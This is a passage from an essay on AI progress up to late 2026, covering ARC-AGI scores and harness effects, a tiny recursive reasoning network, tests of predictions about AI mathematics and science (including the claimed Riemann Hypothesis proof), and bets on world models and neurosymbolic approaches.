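In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. His claim about scaling up text prediction therefore held, though what was missing turned out to be something added to language models rather than something that replaced them.

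ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, followed the same course in much less time. Models first scored below 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% two months later.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Humans can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's reports, the best model scored 0.50% at first, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day as its 62.7% result.

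### The model and its harness

The two September scores came from the same model in different harnesses. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher came from its Provider Adapter harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it at any one time. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was an artificial general intelligence.

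The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly fair. The last 37 points did come from the harness, but the harness only manages context, which keeps the model's earlier discoveries available. The model still has to choose each move in an unfamiliar game. A notebook similarly helps a person play a long game by recording the rules, but the person has to work them out first.

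Testing one model in two harnesses can't show precisely how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the harness. A better experiment would run several models, weak and strong, in both harnesses. If the weak models also jumped to nearly 100%, most of the result would be due to the harness. If only the strongest models did, the harness would be removing an obstacle to an ability they already had.

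What the harness contains also matters. If programmers wrote strategies for particular kinds of game into it, they would be adding to a list of skills, as Cyc's staff did. But a rule for deciding what to keep in memory can be useful in any subject, so it seems reasonable to count it as part of a general procedure. On that view, the procedure that scored 99.9% is the trained model and the harness together.

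Neither score measures intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because the games limit how much experience a system gets during the test but not how much it had beforehand. Astra had already been trained on far more text than any person could read. The ARC Prize Foundation had also released a preview with playable games in July 2025, so Astra's makers had known the format of the test for more than a year. The scores are good evidence that a system with that training can learn small, unfamiliar games from little experience, but not that the training itself was efficient.

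### A very small network

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, took the opposite approach in *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million weights, one ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. It scored about 45% on the first ARC-AGI and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of early 2025, scored 37% and 4.9% in her comparison.

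The network improves its answer by going over it repeatedly:

1. Start with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper.
2. Update the scratch paper several times, each time looking at the puzzle, the current answer and the scratch paper itself.
3. Use the scratch paper to revise the answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to a fixed limit.

The same small network does every update, so it can carry out many steps of computation without many layers. This eases the limit on how much a standard Transformer can compute for each input.

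This is a good example of an idea substituting for scale, but the comparison makes the small network look better than it is. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on ARC puzzles and many altered copies of them, and trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes. Her method works for several kinds of grid puzzle, but each trained network handles only the kind it was trained on, and none can read a sentence. Large models have since far outscored it on ARC-AGI-2. The result shows that a model needs far fewer than a trillion weights to do some abstract reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the method would still have an advantage on problems that require a lot of knowledge about the world.

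### Three predictions and the record so far

In the 2025 dialogue, Tsvi listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do "in the next few years":

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as the ones people invent
- do insightful science on their own
- perform as well as the models of the time after training on 300 times less data

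The period isn't over, so the record can refute these predictions but can't yet confirm them.

Mathematics has changed the most. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and then solved the last one that no AI system had solved. The result is impressive, but somebody else had chosen the problems and knew the answers, so it barely tests Tsvi's prediction about concepts.

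Open problems are a better test, provided nobody has already published a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about. A year later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether its ideas are new or interesting.

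The most striking case came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Byrnes had used it as an example of an unsolved problem that might have a short proof, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* mentions a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument massively.

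Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real setting, where Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example concerns a 1969 proof of a similar statement. That proof relies on a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The new argument replaces the tool with a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested that the chain's length be the square root of the length of the sum under study. He says there were tens of such surprises.

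Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported five days after the announcement that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library had verified the proof. The division of credit is less certain because it rests on the account of one Anthropic employee, who admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

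If the proof is correct, Tsvi's first prediction still holds mainly because of how it was worded. Claude didn't work on its own, since a mathematician guided it, and a proof isn't the same as a collection of new concepts. But it would be odd if an argument of this size contained no ideas that mathematicians found interesting once they understood it. The prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2025, though mathematicians will need time to read the work before anyone can say whether the prediction has failed. Forecasters were also surprised. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that one week earlier they still expected a proof around 2035.

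The evidence on science is thinner. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude wasn't working unaided, so this case doesn't refute Tsvi's second prediction.

His third prediction has held up best. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in the last few years, and thinks companies have mostly widened and improved the data instead. The BabyLM experiments are the main evidence to the contrary. Their larger track allows 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens. GPT-2 was trained on about 9 billion tokens, so the models that matched it used around 70 times less data. That is a real gain in efficiency,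 but it is less than 300 times, and GPT-2 is a far easier target than the models of 2025.

Tsvi later said that he should have written 1,000 or 3,000 times less data instead of 300, because he had in mind ten times the number of books that a well-read person has read by the age of 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, ten times as much is 2 billion words. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 300 times less data would still be 50 billion tokens. Changing a prediction afterwards makes it less likely to fail, but the new number fits his reason better.

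Driving shows the same gap between people and machines. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a journalist recalls passing her driving test after 50 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, since she had already spent years learning to see and move, with a brain that evolution had prepared for both.

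### Who is betting on a new idea

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to look for something better than scaled-up language models. Ilya Sutskever, whose 2012 work on image recognition did much to start the race for scale, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company had raised 3 billion dollars and little else was known about it.

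Most of the other bets are on world models or on learning from experience. A world model predicts what will happen next, or what an action will lead to. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants world models to predict a compressed description of a scene and ignore details such as individual pixels. A second system would use these predictions to choose actions and learn from the results. A robot using an early version moved objects it had never seen before. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars, as has World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li.

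It isn't clear that language models lack world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later experiment, a network learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible streets. Next-token prediction can evidently produce a model of a simple world, but a network can also give good answers without a coherent one.

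David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has raised more than a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants systems to learn everything from their own experience, without imitating people, which is close to Sutton's position. AlphaZero is good evidence that this works in games with exact rules and a clear winner. Silver's company has no product yet, and its hardest problem will probably be finding equally clear rewards for tasks outside games.

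A smaller group wants to combine language models with explicit symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. He thinks a system needs a graph of concepts that it can keep changing after training. His company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at the news site Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task, and it produced something similar that looked passable to them, so this example doesn't show that the symbols were necessary.

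Some of these people still expect scale to matter. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, describes current world models as roughly equivalent to GPT-2, and improving them will take far more data, preferably video of people doing ordinary tasks. If that works, it will be another case of a new idea that needed a great deal of scaling to succeed.

The large AI companies are still scaling up language models, and most leading researchers expect this to keep improving them in the near future. Some of these companies are also looking for new ideas in case scaling is not enough. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

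Perhaps few people think scale alone is enough. Even Demski, who was defending short timelines against Tsvi, gave scale alone at most a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by mid-2030, and that estimate assumed that the computation used in the largest training runs would grow 568-fold in five years. He was also counting on further changes of method, comparable to training on human feedback or on checkable problems. These changes are much smaller than the ones LeCun and Silver have in mind, and a company can make them without giving up language models.
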